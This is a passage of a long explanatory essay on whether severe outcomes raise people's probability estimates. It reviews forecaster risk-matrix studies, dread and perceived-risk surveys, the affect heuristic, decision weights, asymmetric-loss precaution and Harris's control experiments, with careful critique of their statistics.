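Liefgreen and colleagues studied speakers rather than listeners, and recruited people who work with forecasts. Some meteorological agencies now warn of the weather's effects as well as the weather itself. The World Meteorological Organization has designed a risk matrix for these warnings, with four rows for likelihood, from "very low" to "high", and four columns for severity, from "minimal" to "severe". The forecaster ticks one cell, and its position determines the colour of the warning, from green to red.

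A grid like this should make forecasters less tempted to overstate the likelihood of a severe outcome, because they can tick "severe" separately. If they had only a probability word, they could express alarm only by choosing a stronger one.

The researchers tested 363 people in Southeast Asia, 150 in a pilot study and 213 in a main study. They recruited mainly through the national weather agencies, but not all participants were working forecasters. In Indonesia they also recruited through a state college of meteorology, and the median age there was 21 in the pilot. In the main study, only 37.5% of the Filipino participants said they prepared forecasts.

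Each scenario described an impact of heavy rain or, in Malaysia, river flooding, and gave its likelihood as a numerical range, such as 60–80%. Participants clicked on the cell for the warning they would issue. Their choice of row should have depended only on the likelihood. The researchers varied the ranges to make the choice less automatic. For instance, 20–40% overlaps two rows in the UK Met Office's scheme, where "very low" means 10–30% and "low" means 30–50%. Unlike the readers of the orchard stories, each participant judged both mild and severe impacts.

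| Country | Pilot: higher row for worse impacts? | Main study: higher row for worse impacts? | Main study: people who gave severe impacts higher rows in total | Main study: did an earlier severe forecast raise the later row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | No (113 people) | Yes (84 people) | 61% | Yes |
| Malaysia | Not included | No significant effect (23 people) | 52% | No |
| Philippines | Yes (37 people) | No significant effect (32 people) | 47% | No |
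| Vietnam | Not included | Yes (74 people) | 79% | Yes |

The main study showed a clear severity effect across the four countries, with a partial eta squared of .17. But of the two countries that also took part in the pilot, the Philippines showed the effect only in the pilot and Indonesia only in the main study.

Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively suggest that language might explain the missing effects in Malaysia and the Philippines, where people took the main study in English rather than their first language. But the Filipino participants in the pilot also worked in English and showed the effect. A recruitment mistake may better explain the result in the Philippines. The email inviting people to the main study contained the research questions, so some participants may have known what the researchers were looking for. Chance could also explain the missing effects, since the main study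 had only 32 people in the Philippines and 23 in Malaysia.

The materials may have affected the Indonesian results. In the pilot, only the Filipino version gave the amount of rain along with each impact, and the Filipino participants distinguished the levels of severity more sharply than the Indonesians did. If people see little difference in severity between two impacts, severity can hardly change their estimates of likelihood. In the main study, the Indonesians received rainfall figures too, and the effect appeared.

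The researchers therefore also looked at perceived severity, meaning the column that each person chose. In every country and in both studies, people who chose a more severe column tended to choose a higher row as well. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person gave both answers with a single click. The pilot's analysis of perceived severity also left out the likelihood stated in the scenario. Forecasters who read "80–100%" and moved towards "severe" because the event was nearly certain would have produced the same pattern, but through the effect of likelihood on severity. The severity levels that the researchers set provide better evidence, and their effect varied between countries.

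The percentages in the table count everyone whose rows for severe impacts added up to even slightly more than their rows for minor ones. Someone who wavered at random between neighbouring rows would be counted nearly half the time, so the figures for Malaysia and the Philippines are not evidence of a hidden effect. Vietnam's 79% is well above what such wavering could produce.

Base rates remain a difficulty here too, since severe impacts are rarer than minor ones. Liefgreen and colleagues acknowledge this and point to work by Harris, Kau and Liefgreen, unpublished at the time, on turning numbers into words in weather warnings. In that work, the event stayed the same and only its consequences changed, as with the island, and people still chose stronger words when the consequences were more severe.

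#### Later warnings and reading back

Forecasters revise their warnings as a storm approaches, so the main study also tested whether an early forecast affects how people interpret a later one. In eight scenarios, the forecast three days ahead gave a low likelihood of either a minor or a severe impact, and the forecast one day ahead always gave a high likelihood of a significant impact. In Indonesia and Vietnam, people ticked a higher likelihood for the final warning if the earlier forecast was for a severe impact, although the evidence about the final event was otherwise the same. There was no such effect in Malaysia, and the difference in the Philippines was in the opposite direction but not statistically significant.

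This carry-over may be reasonable. If a severe impact seemed possible two days earlier, a forecaster may reasonably suspect that the latest forecast is too mild, which would make significant damage more likely. Still, the latest warning in a series can reflect a scenario that the forecasters have dropped. Issuing an additional warning at three days did not alone detectably increase the severity effect.

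Participants then acted as listeners, estimating the percentage likelihood conveyed by warnings already marked on a matrix. For ticks in the same row, they gave higher percentages when the impact was severe. The difference appeared in every row in Indonesia and Vietnam and in the "medium" and "high" rows in Malaysia, but was not significant in any row in the Philippines. Patt and Schrag would have predicted lower percentages for severe impacts, because these participants were the people most likely to know that forecasters exaggerate and could have corrected for it.

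When severity raises both the probability word people choose and the way others interpret it, a probability can grow as people pass it on. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a disastrous flood at 45%. Under the Met Office's scheme that is "low", but he ticks "medium" because of what the flood would do. A minister who sees "medium" beside "severe" takes it to mean 70%. The estimate has risen by 25 percentage points, though neither has received new evidence. Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024), in *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, call this kind of growth the "probability escalation effect".

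Few participants endorsed the practice when asked about it explicitly. The researchers showed them a warning for a minor impact and asked how they would mark a severe impact with the same low likelihood. Participants could change only the impact column, or also move up a likelihood row. Between 17% and 19% chose to move up in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, and 32% did so in Vietnam. How often people said they would do this had almost no relation to how often they had done it (a correlation of .03). Liefgreen and colleagues caution that their questions were not designed to measure awareness thoroughly, but the result suggests that asking forecasters is a poor way to learn whether they inflate likelihoods.

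### Giving numbers with the words

The obvious remedy is to put a number next to the phrase. Patt and Schrag recommended that climate scientists do this whenever they use the IPCC's vocabulary, because many readers won't keep looking up a table at the front of a long report. Official bodies have reason to prefer words, though, because experts who cannot agree on a number may agree on "unlikely". Without that option, they might leave a remote disaster out of the report. A range such as "unlikely (10–33%)" keeps most of this advantage.

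Adding a number to a probability word can greatly reduce misunderstanding. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only that a side effect was "common" put its probability at 67.5% on average, while those who read "common, 10 out of 100" put it at 33.6%. For "very common", the average fell from 74.9% to 53.7% when "40 out of 100" was added. These comparisons were between formats rather than levels of severity, so they don't show whether a number removes a severity effect. They do show that a number reduces the error to which severity could contribute, though a large error remains. People who were told "10 out of 100" still overestimated the probability by more than 20 percentage points on average.

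One reason is that many people find numbers hard. Goethe University Frankfurt's *One in 1,000 Dies* describes a study of 4,637 US adults in which only 34% could pick out the largest value in an unordered series. It also reports that Brian Zikmund-Fisher, a professor of health behaviour, advised in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2025 avoiding vague terms such as "unlikely" and "very rare" and presenting numbers in a form people can follow.

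Even readers who understand a percentage may find it larger in some contexts than in others. Windschitl and Weber (1999), in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, told people that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. People who thought she was going to Calcutta described this as more likely than those who thought she was going to Honolulu, and later remembered a higher number. The disease was the same for both groups, but the destination changed what they associated with it. *The Effect of Catastrophe Potential on the Interpretation of Numerical Probabilities* (1997) is closer to a test of severity. People rated the same sort of numerical probability as larger when the hazard could cause a catastrophe, and a second study found similar results after controlling for base rates. These ratings may partly express people's attitudes to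 the hazard, so they are weaker evidence of what people believe than a change in their percentage estimates would be.

A risk matrix needs the same precaution as a phrase. In Indonesia's main study and in Vietnam, severity still affected which likelihood row people chose, even though the matrix had a separate column for severity and people had read explicit percentages just before they clicked. The colours may add to the effect, since a forecaster who wants a red warning may have to move up a row to get it, although Liefgreen and colleagues found that this was not a major cause of their results. They also note that the colours could have the opposite effect, because a red warning is expensive and disruptive, and a forecaster may understate a likelihood to avoid issuing one. Because each warning has only one tick, the matrix also cannot show that a storm will probably do minor damage but might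 do much worse.

An organisation that uses a matrix should therefore keep the original percentage and the exact event it refers to alongside the tick, and pass both on. Later readers can then use the estimate itself instead of converting a row back into a number. If only "medium likelihood, severe impact" survives, anyone who multiplies the two may count severity twice, as the council of the low island did. Subtracting a standard allowance would not correct the figure, because the forecaster may have raised the likelihood, left it alone or lowered it to avoid a red warning. Someone has to ask what number the forecaster had before choosing the cell.

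## Telling dread and perceived risk from judged probability

Much of the evidence that frightening dangers seem more likely comes from surveys in which people rated how risky something was, without giving its probability as a number or in words. People rate nuclear power as riskier than cars, although cars kill and injure far more people. They may overestimate the chance of a reactor accident, but a risk rating can't show whether they do.

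### What the surveys asked

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published a study that became the model for this research. They gave members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and the members' husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies ranging from bicycles to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 US adults recruited online in 2013 and kept the wording as close to the original as they could.

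Of the 75 participants, 33 rated risk and the others rated benefit. The risk raters were instructed to consider "the risk of dying as a consequence of this activity or technology". They ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the rest by comparison, so an item twice as risky would get 20. Handguns averaged 77, nuclear power 64, motor vehicles 50 and bicycles 20.

These scores have no unit, so a score of 64 for nuclear power does not mean 64%. One person rating the risk of dying might reasonably think of the total number of deaths, another of the danger to each person exposed, and a third of the worst accident she can imagine.

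All 75 people then rated each item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how far skill or care can prevent harm, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it at a gut level, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

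The last scale is easy to misread, because it does contain the word "likely". But it asks about death once something has already gone wrong, which is only one part of the calculation:

probability of death = probability of a mishap × probability of death if there is a mishap

Commercial aviation scored 5.57 on this scale and bicycles 3.42. Someone who thinks plane crashes almost never happen can still give aviation a high score, because few people survive them. None of the nine scales measured how likely people thought a mishap was.

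### What dread contains and what it predicts

Fischhoff and his colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together across the items, and found two groups. One, now called unknown risk, covers dangers that are new, delayed and poorly understood. The other is dread. In the table, a loading near 1 means that a quality is closely related to the dread factor, and a loading near 0 means that it is hardly related.

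| Rated quality | Loading on dread, 1978 | Loading on dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A mishap is likely to be fatal | .91 | .67 |
| People dread it at a gut level | .60 | .90 |
| It kills many people at once | .55 | .85 |
| People exposed cannot control it | .24 | .88 |
| People do not choose the risk | .03 | .65 |

Dread in this technical sense therefore includes more than fear, and what it includes has changed. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small for a formal comparison, but later studies by the original group had already found lack of control in the dread factor. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, repeated the study with 382 people and added newer worries such as global warming and fake news. The same two factors appeared in the average ratings, but individual people's ratings supported them only modestly.

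Dread predicts perceived risk well. In the 2013 data, the dread and unknown-risk factors together accounted for about 60% of the differences in average perceived risk between the 30 items. Perceived risk was higher for items with more dread and lower for items with more unknown risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine qualities separately, the gut-level dread scale was no longer a significant predictor. This is unsurprising with only 30 items and nine qualities that overlap so much, but it means that the whole cluster of qualities, rather than the feeling of dread alone, predicts perceived risk.

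Even if the survey had asked for probabilities, it could not have isolated a severity effect, because hazards such as handguns and food colouring have different base rates. The analysis also uses averages, so it can't show whether the people who dread nuclear power most also rate it as riskier than others do. And people may dread some things because they already believe those things are dangerous.

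*Rating the Risks*, a 1979 paper by the same group, compared lay people's ratings of risk with experts' ratings. The experts' average ratings correlated .92 with the number of deaths per year, and they seemed to treat the two as the same thing. In three groups of lay people, the correlation was only .50 to .62. Either the lay people had the death rates wrong or they were rating something other than deaths.

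The paper's "disaster multiplier" may provide part of the answer. The researchers used it to scale up each person's estimate of deaths in an average year to an estimate for a disastrous one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in the disastrous year. This is a belief about severity, so a respondent could think such a year a one-in-a-million event and still rate the risk higher because of it.

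Perceived risk is no better as a measure of how much precaution people want. People in both studies also judged how much safer, if at all, each activity would have to become before its risk was acceptable. In 1978, people wanted greater safety improvements for the items they rated riskier, with correlations of .66 and .75 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were .19 and .25, neither of them significant. Handguns had the highest perceived risk on the list, but the average answer was that their risk needed almost no change.

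### The affect heuristic

The best-known explanation for why dreaded things seem riskier is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by how good or bad it feels. According to *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, the images that people associate with a thing carry feelings of varying strength, and people consult those feelings instead of weighing the pros and cons, particularly when the judgment is complex or their attention is limited. The paper suggests that people may also use these feelings to judge probabilities, much as they judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind.

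If people treat their feelings as a clue to how likely an outcome is, the affect heuristic could produce a severity effect by distorting their beliefs. The thought of a flood covering an island feels terrible, so people would judge the flood more likely. Most of the evidence, however, concerns ratings of risk and benefit rather than judgments of probability.

If people rate a hazard's risk and benefit from a single feeling about it, the two ratings should move in opposite directions. Someone who dislikes nuclear power, for example, would call it risky and useless. In reality, risk and benefit often go together, since people rarely tolerate something that is both dangerous and worthless. Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that the inverse relationship between the two ratings depended on how a person felt about the hazard in general.

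The inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit does not appear in every kind of data. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no correlation between the two across their 30 items, and the original study had found none either. In their 2013 data, however, one group of people rated risk and another rated benefit, so a mental shortcut would have linked the two ratings less directly than if the same person had given both.

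A correlation also can't show that feelings drive the ratings. Finucane and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, reported in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000). In the first, the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit was stronger when people answered under time pressure, as expected if they rely more on feelings when they have less time to think. In the second, people read about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, and the researchers checked whether their rating of the other changed.

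Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on scales from 1 to 10. They then read a passage about each technology that described either its risks or its benefits as high or low, and rated the risks and benefits again. In the passage on the low benefits of natural gas, participants read that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or running motors.

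| What people read | Predicted change in the other rating | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. Efendic and colleagues also repeated the original calculation, which gave correlations of −.87 in the American sample and −.84 in the British one, compared with −.74 in 2000. These correlations make the changes seem larger than they are in the table. Each is based on only 12 pairs of test statistics, one pair for each combination of passage and technology. It therefore shows how consistently the two ratings moved in opposite directions, but is a poor measure of how far they moved.

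The passages about benefits are the most relevant to severity, because they gave people a reason to like or dislike a technology without telling them anything new about its dangers. Praise lowered the risk rating by about six-tenths of a point. Criticism lowered the benefit rating, as intended, but did not raise the risk rating. That was the only prediction that failed, and it is the one most like a severity effect, in which something worse also seems more dangerous. The resemblance is loose, though, because a fuel that cannot run a refrigerator is not frightening, and Efendic and colleagues suggest that low benefits may arouse too little feeling.

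Efendic and colleagues also note that neither their study nor the original showed that a change in feeling caused the change in the ratings. People may take "risky" to mean something like "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case praise for a technology would lower its risk rating without changing anyone's view of what might go wrong. They also mention newer work in which recalling examples of a hazard affected risk judgments more than feelings did. Given the replication, it is fairly safe to say that information about benefits can change perceived risk, but it is much less clear whether anyone's judged probability of an accident changed.

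### Feelings that come from somewhere else

Other experiments did ask about frequency or likelihood. In 1983, Johnson and Tversky asked people to estimate how many people die each year from a range of causes. Such an estimate is much harder to mistake for an attitude than a rating of risk is. Those who had first read a sad, newspaper-style account of a death gave higher estimates, even for causes unrelated to the story.

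Psychologists call a feeling of this kind incidental, because its source is unrelated to the judgment. That helps to isolate the role of emotion, but the result isn't an example of the severity effect, because every reader judged the same causes of death and only their mood differed. The orchard experiments changed the harm itself. Johnson and Tversky's result makes it more plausible that the feelings aroused by a severe outcome could raise its judged probability, but it doesn't show that they do.

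Unpleasant emotions may not all affect judgments of risk in the same way. Lerner and Keltner proposed that each emotion shapes how people see the world, with fear bringing a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, and anger a sense of certainty and control. Fear should therefore make people more pessimistic about what will happen to them, and anger more optimistic. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), they reported this pattern both in people who were fearful or angry by temperament and in people they had made fearful or angry.

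The distinction would matter when correcting an estimate. Fear of a flood might raise people's estimates, while anger about an attack might lower them, even if both would kill the same number of people. But the evidence has since weakened. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of the four original studies with 780 Americans. Participants rated their own chances of 23 events, such as developing cancer or receiving an award, compared with those of others of the same age and gender.

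Fearful people were more pessimistic, as predicted. Angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall (a correlation of −.15). Anger went with more optimism only after Lu and colleagues statistically removed the influence of fear and happiness, which are closely related to it. This adjustment follows the original method and makes sense because angry people also tend to be fearful. But the unadjusted correlation better describes actual angry forecasters, who may also be afraid.

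For bad events, the ones that matter here, anger went with more pessimism even after the adjustment, just as fear did. The predicted optimism came from good events. It also appeared for events that people found ambiguous, where the theory expects it most, but when Lu and colleagues sorted the events by their own participants' ratings, six of the seven ambiguous ones were good, so the result for ambiguity may partly reflect good events. Chambers (2024) recommended the replication for acceptance in a piece whose title, *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, sums up the results fairly.

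Two features of the replication limit what it can show about judged probability. It measured temperament and did not repeat the study that induced emotions, so it can't show that fear causes pessimism. Some fearful people may have good reason to expect bad events, such as living in a dangerous area. The question also asked people to compare their own chances with other people's. If fear led someone to think cancer was twice as likely for everybody, her answer would stay at "average", and the data would not show the change in her belief.

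None of these studies tests misattributed arousal, Vosgerau's idea that people mistake excitement for a sign that an outcome is likely.

### When behaviour changes and the probability need not

Probability neglect could lead a frightened islander to pay as much for a sea wall against a 1% risk as against a 10% risk. It also affects travellers. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, describes how some people take the train after a plane crash that looks like terrorism. Some of them admit that the risk of flying is tiny, but they avoid it partly because they don't want to spend the flight afraid. Inferring from their behaviour that they judge the probability of a crash to be high would contradict what they say they believe.

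Sunstein also gives the example of a person who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing $900. The expected loss is 90 cents, but a cautious person might still pay $100. A person who would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of the same loss, where the expected loss is less than one cent, is making a mistake. Sunstein argues that large differences in probability usually still matter to people, but much less than they should.

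A related finding concerns the weight that people give to a probability when they choose. In prospect theory, a widely used account of how people make risky choices, the decision-maker does not multiply the value of an outcome by its probability p but by a decision weight w(p):

influence of an outcome on the choice = w(p) × value of the outcome

The weight people give a small probability when making a choice is usually larger than the probability itself, which helps explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee reported that this overweighting is stronger when the outcome arouses strong feelings, and that further differences in probability then matter relatively little.

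Suppose a woman knows that she has a 1% chance of losing $100 and would pay $5 to avoid it. Dividing the payment by the loss gives a decision weight of 0.05, but if asked how likely the loss is, she would say 1%. Now suppose the threat is an electric shock that she would pay $100 to avoid if it were certain. If she would pay $40 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $60 to avoid a 99% chance, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The first 1% chance raises the weight from 0 to 0.4 and the next 98 percentage points add only 0.2, while her belief matches the stated odds throughout.

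Someone who neglects a probability makes little use of it, whereas someone who overweights it gives it too much influence. We often cannot tell which a person is doing from the amount she pays. A frightened person may overestimate a danger as well as overreact to it, and the only way to find out is to ask her how likely she thinks the danger is.

### Reading a study that says dread raises perceived risk

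A reader who comes across such a claim can check it in three steps.

1. Find the exact question that participants answered. It is often in the methods section or an appendix, because abstracts tend to use "risk", "threat" and "likelihood" interchangeably. If the question does mention likelihood, check which event it refers to, since the chance of dying in a crash is not the chance of a crash.
2. See whether the event and the evidence about it stayed the same while the harm changed. A comparison of nuclear power with bicycles fails this test. A study of incidental emotion passes the first half of it but changes the mood and leaves the harm alone.
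3. Match the claim to the answer that changed, using the table.

| What rose in the study | What the study can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage or frequency, with only the harm changed | A severity effect on the stated probability | Whether belief changed or only the answer |
| A percentage or frequency, with only the mood changed | An effect of incidental emotion on estimates | Whether a severe outcome would have the same effect |
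| A rating of risk | Higher perceived risk | Whether anyone thought the event more likely |
| Payment, avoidance or support for regulation | More demand for precaution | Whether people raised, ignored or overweighted the probability |

A 2006 experiment by Keller and colleagues, cited by Efendic and colleagues, shows how the steps work. People who had looked at photographs of houses in flooded regions perceived a higher risk. Because the outcome was perceived risk, the study belongs in the third row. Besides arousing feelings, the photographs may have served as evidence by reminding people that such floods happen. The experiment therefore supports the claim that pictures of a disaster raise perceived risk. To show a severity effect, the researchers would have had to give everyone the same facts about how often the river floods, vary only the damage, and ask for the chance of a flood in percent.

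## Checking whether the answer was raised as a precaution

Even an experiment that asks for a percentage and changes only the harm doesn't show whether people gave the worse outcome a higher number because they thought it more likely or because they were being cautious. Someone who is unsure of a probability has to choose one figure from a range that seems reasonable. If the event would be terrible, she may choose a figure near the top because overestimating the probability is safer than underestimating it. Weber proposed this asymmetric loss explanation for probability words, and Harris and colleagues used it in their 2009 article to explain the orchard results.

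How far a person raises her estimate as a precaution should depend on how bad the outcome is. In Harris's example, a person whose colleague is in hospital with meningitis has good reason to lean towards a high estimate of her own chance of catching it, because ignoring the first symptoms could delay her treatment. If the colleague had a cold, neither overestimating nor underestimating her chance of catching it would matter much, so she would have little reason to adjust her estimate in either direction.

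### How far a careful person would raise the answer

Suppose an engineer has to state the chance that a dam will fail within fifty years. She has records of 40 similar dams, two of which failed in that time. That suggests a failure rate of about 5%, but with so few dams, the true rate could also be 2% or 10%. A Beta(2, 38) distribution, a standard curve for uncertainty about a proportion, describes her uncertainty well. Its average is 5%, and it gives a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 1% and 12%.

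Now suppose that each percentage point by which she underestimates the rate costs k times as much as each point by which she overestimates it. Let a be her answer and F(a) the probability, in her view, that the true rate is below a. If she raises her answer slightly, she saves k units when the true rate is higher than a and loses one unit when it is lower. She should therefore keep raising it as long as k × [1 − F(a)] is greater than F(a), and stop when the two are equal:

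F(a) = k / (k + 1)

If both mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and she should give the figure that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below. If underestimates are nine times as bad as overestimates, she should give the figure that she is 90% sure the true rate doesn't exceed. The last column of the table shows what she would say if she had records of 400 dams, 20 of which had failed.

| Cost of underestimating, relative to overestimating (k) | Chance that the true rate is below her answer | Answer from 40 dams | Answer from 400 dams |
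|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 75% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| 9 | 90% | 9.6% | 6.4% |

With 40 dams, her answer more than doubles between the first row and the last, although her evidence is the same. Calculating the expected loss from a failure requires the average of her distribution, which is 5% in every row. Multiplying the damage by 9.6% instead would nearly double the result.

The derivation also shows when this precaution should disappear. If nobody can do anything about the dam, an estimate that is too high or too low does no harm, so she has no reason to move away from her best guess. If she knows the rate exactly, she has no range to choose from, and her answer is the same for every value of k. The rise should be largest when she is very unsure and someone is about to act on her answer.

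If overestimating is worse than underestimating, the answer should fall. Weber describes an experiment by Birnbaum and Stegner in which people judged the "true" value of a used car on behalf of either a buyer or a seller. In her illustration, a mechanic values an old Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle who likes to fix cars values it at $1,800. Giving the mechanic more weight produces $2,150, but a buyer who is afraid of paying too much might settle on $2,025 and a seller who is afraid of accepting too little on $2,275. Birnbaum and Stegner's participants likewise gave lower values for buyers and higher values for sellers. Harris cites a study by Lawrence and O'Connor, who varied the costs of different errors and found that people's forecasts of business data shifted with them. So people respond to the consequences of being wrong, at least when they are estimating a price or a sales figure.

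Weber and Harris disagree about whether good outcomes should raise estimates too. Weber expects them to, because someone who underestimates her chance of success may not try. Harris counts only negative consequences as costs, so on his definition there is no asymmetry when the worst possible result is that a good thing doesn't happen. His definition fits the four studies in which he found no effect of good outcomes, but it is unusual in decision theory, where missing a $100 benefit normally counts as a $100 cost. If Weber is right to count missed benefits as costs, those null results are evidence against the precaution explanation, unless participants saw no way for anyone to bring about the good outcome.

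The effect in the orchard was also small by this calculation. If each participant was unsure of the share of bad trees by about ten percentage points, roughly as much as participants differed from one another, a rise of three points corresponds to a k of about 1.6. Few people would say that failing to protect a child from poison is only 1.6 times as bad as protecting her needlessly. Either the participants were surer of their estimates than this assumes, or they adjusted them much less than full precaution would justify.

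### Precaution in the belief or only in the answer

Asymmetric loss could raise either the probability a person judges or the one she states. Weber suggests a process that would raise the judged probability. A person starts with the usual meaning of a probability phrase, then imagines possible higher and lower values. If the outcome is severe, she imagines more of the higher values because she is afraid of underestimating the probability, and her estimate drifts upwards. She might never notice the drift, and she would rely on the higher estimate in her own plans.

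Response bias changes the probability the engineer reports without changing what she believes. She thinks 5% is right but writes 10%, and she needn't intend to deceive anyone. She may assume that anyone who asks about a dam wants a cautious figure, or work in a firm where everybody rounds up.

An engineer might raise her answer to guard against her own mistakes, or because the owner might ignore a smaller number. Knowing the true rate exactly would not remove the wish to influence him, so the prediction that exact knowledge abolishes the effect applies only to the first motive. The wish to influence others may be why severity still affected some of the weather professionals, even though they had explicit percentages. Harris thinks it more likely that his participants' beliefs shifted without their noticing, but he considers the question hard to settle.

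### Two experiments on control

Harris thought that control distinguished the orchard scenario from the bomber studies, in which severity made no detectable difference. The farmer could keep his daughter away from the trees, whereas the bomb would land somewhere in the circle whatever anyone estimated. Harris tested this idea in two new experiments.

In the first, Study 6 of the thesis, everyone read about the poisonous apples. Half learned that the farmer had tried many solutions, could not keep his free-spirited daughter out of the orchard and had no feasible steps left. The other half learned that he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting his daughter, and that he had asked for the estimate to help him decide. After exclusions, 192 people remained.

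People gave higher estimates when the farmer still had a decision to make. The test statistics imply a gap of about 3.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.6 (p of about .013). The gap was absent where more than 90% of the trees were bad. Harris also compared these results with the first two orchard studies. When the farmer could do nothing, estimates for poisonous apples did not differ significantly from the earlier estimates for sour ones. The explanation predicts this, but the estimates came from separate studies, and Harris did not randomly assign people between them.

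Every apple in Study 6 was poisonous, so the study shows an effect of control but cannot show by itself that control changes the effect of severity. The two stories also differed in other ways. Only the version with the fence described the farmer as very concerned that his daughter might eat a poisonous apple by mistake, and only its readers were asked for help. Either detail might have raised the estimates. The danger of the fence itself should have lowered them, because it gave readers a reason not to exaggerate.

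Study 7 varied severity and control together. The Royal Air Force (RAF) needed a training site, and debris from its planes could fall on any square of a grid that showed a river running through land. The land was either a densely populated town, where debris would kill anyone beneath it, or an uninhabited wasteland, where it would only leave litter. In the version with control, the site was only the current favourite, and the RAF had asked for the estimate. In the version without control, the RAF had to use the site because no other airspace was available, and nobody in the story had asked for an estimate. The analysis included 205 people.

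The explanation predicts a high estimate from the group that judged the town while the RAF could still choose another site, and similar, lower estimates from the other three groups. Harris reports the averages only in a graph, but they can be approximated from his test statistics if the four groups were about equal in size. The table shows how many percentage points each group's average was above the lowest.

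| | Debris would litter a wasteland | Debris would kill people in a town |
|---|---|---|
| The RAF has no other airspace | 0 | about +1 |
| The RAF can still choose and has asked for the estimate | about +1 | about +5 |

This looks very much like the prediction, but the statistical support is weaker than the pattern suggests. Showing that severity matters more when there is control requires a significant interaction, meaning that the effect of severity differs reliably between the two rows. Harris found significant effects of both severity and control, but no significant interaction. In the reconstruction, the effect of severity differs between the rows by about three points, with a 95% interval from roughly −1.5 to 8.

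Harris relies instead on planned comparisons. He reports that severity had a significant effect when the RAF could still choose (F = 2.51, p < .05) and none when it could not (F = 0.27). But with this many participants, an F of 2.51 is not significant (p ≈ .12). The figure is probably a misprint. In a design like this one, the F values for the two comparisons must add up to at least the F for severity overall, which is 4.17, but the reported values add up to only 2.78. Harris's other results imply an F of about 5.8 for the first comparison (p ≈ .02), so his conclusion about it is probably right.

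A significant result in one row and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the rows differ. Harris's second planned test compares the group judging the town under control with the other three groups combined. Its result was strong (F = 10.17), but the test also picks up the separate effects of severity and control. If each of these had added a couple of points to the estimates, without either changing the other's effect, the test would still have been significant, with a p-value of about .02.

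The missing interaction doesn't refute the explanation either. If severity raised estimates by four points when the outcome could be controlled and not at all when it couldn't, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about two times in five. The two studies make it fairly likely that people give higher estimates for a severe outcome when someone can still act on those estimates. They provide much less evidence that severity has no effect when nobody can. They also varied both whether anyone could act and whether someone had asked for the number. An adviser whose estimates go to a minister would want to know which of these mattered, because she is always answering someone who has a decision to make.

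### Severity effects without any decision

Later experiments by the same group are hard to reconcile with the strict version of the prediction. In 2017, Harris and colleagues used stories about dice and chemicals that mentioned no decision that depended on the estimate. They also ran two experiments with real money, in which no estimate could change which counter came out of the bag. Severity still raised estimates in the stories and in the first money experiment.

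The explanation can fit almost any finding if researchers decide whether a story involves control only after seeing the results. A defender could say participants imagined that the city could warn people not to drink the water, or that a player could refuse the bet. But participants could equally have imagined an evacuation in the bomber story, where severity had no detectable effect. Researchers would need to ask participants beforehand, or ask a separate group, what they think anyone could still do.

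The same difficulty affects Harris's attempt to explain the mixed results on probability words. He notes that Weber and Hilton found a reliable effect of severity only in four medical scenarios borrowed from earlier research. In the most severe of these, a person considering a flu shot heard that there was "a chance" of life-threatening side effects, so she had a decision to make. In Weber and Hilton's own scenarios, a doctor at an annual check-up tells a patient, for instance, that there is a slight chance of an ulcer in the coming year. Harris argues that this patient has no decision to make, so severity should make no difference. But Weber's own example was the patient who underestimates a slight chance of cancer and skips check-ups. On Weber's account, the patient who hears about the ulcer does have a decision to make, so Weber and Harris, who did most to develop the explanation, would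 classify the same scenario differently.

Harris is more convincing on an experiment by Fischer and Jungermann, which he reports as finding no effect. They told people that similar drugs caused headaches in 10 out of 1,000 cases, then asked what "rarely" meant in a leaflet about a drug's side effects. Harris argues that such a precise figure leaves readers with little uncertainty, so asymmetric loss should hardly move their answers. But he offered this explanation after the result was known, and no experiment here varied how precisely people knew the probability while keeping everything else the same. That would be a good test, because the calculation shows how much the effect should shrink as the evidence improves.

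### Whether fear alone could explain the results

Fear might instead explain the higher estimates, since the affect heuristic could raise an estimate even if people never considered what it was for. Harris gives two reasons why fear cannot explain his results. The feared outcome was the same whether or not the farmer could act, so fear should have raised both sets of estimates equally. People also usually feel more afraid when they have less control, so fear should have made the estimates higher when the farmer could do nothing, but they were lower.

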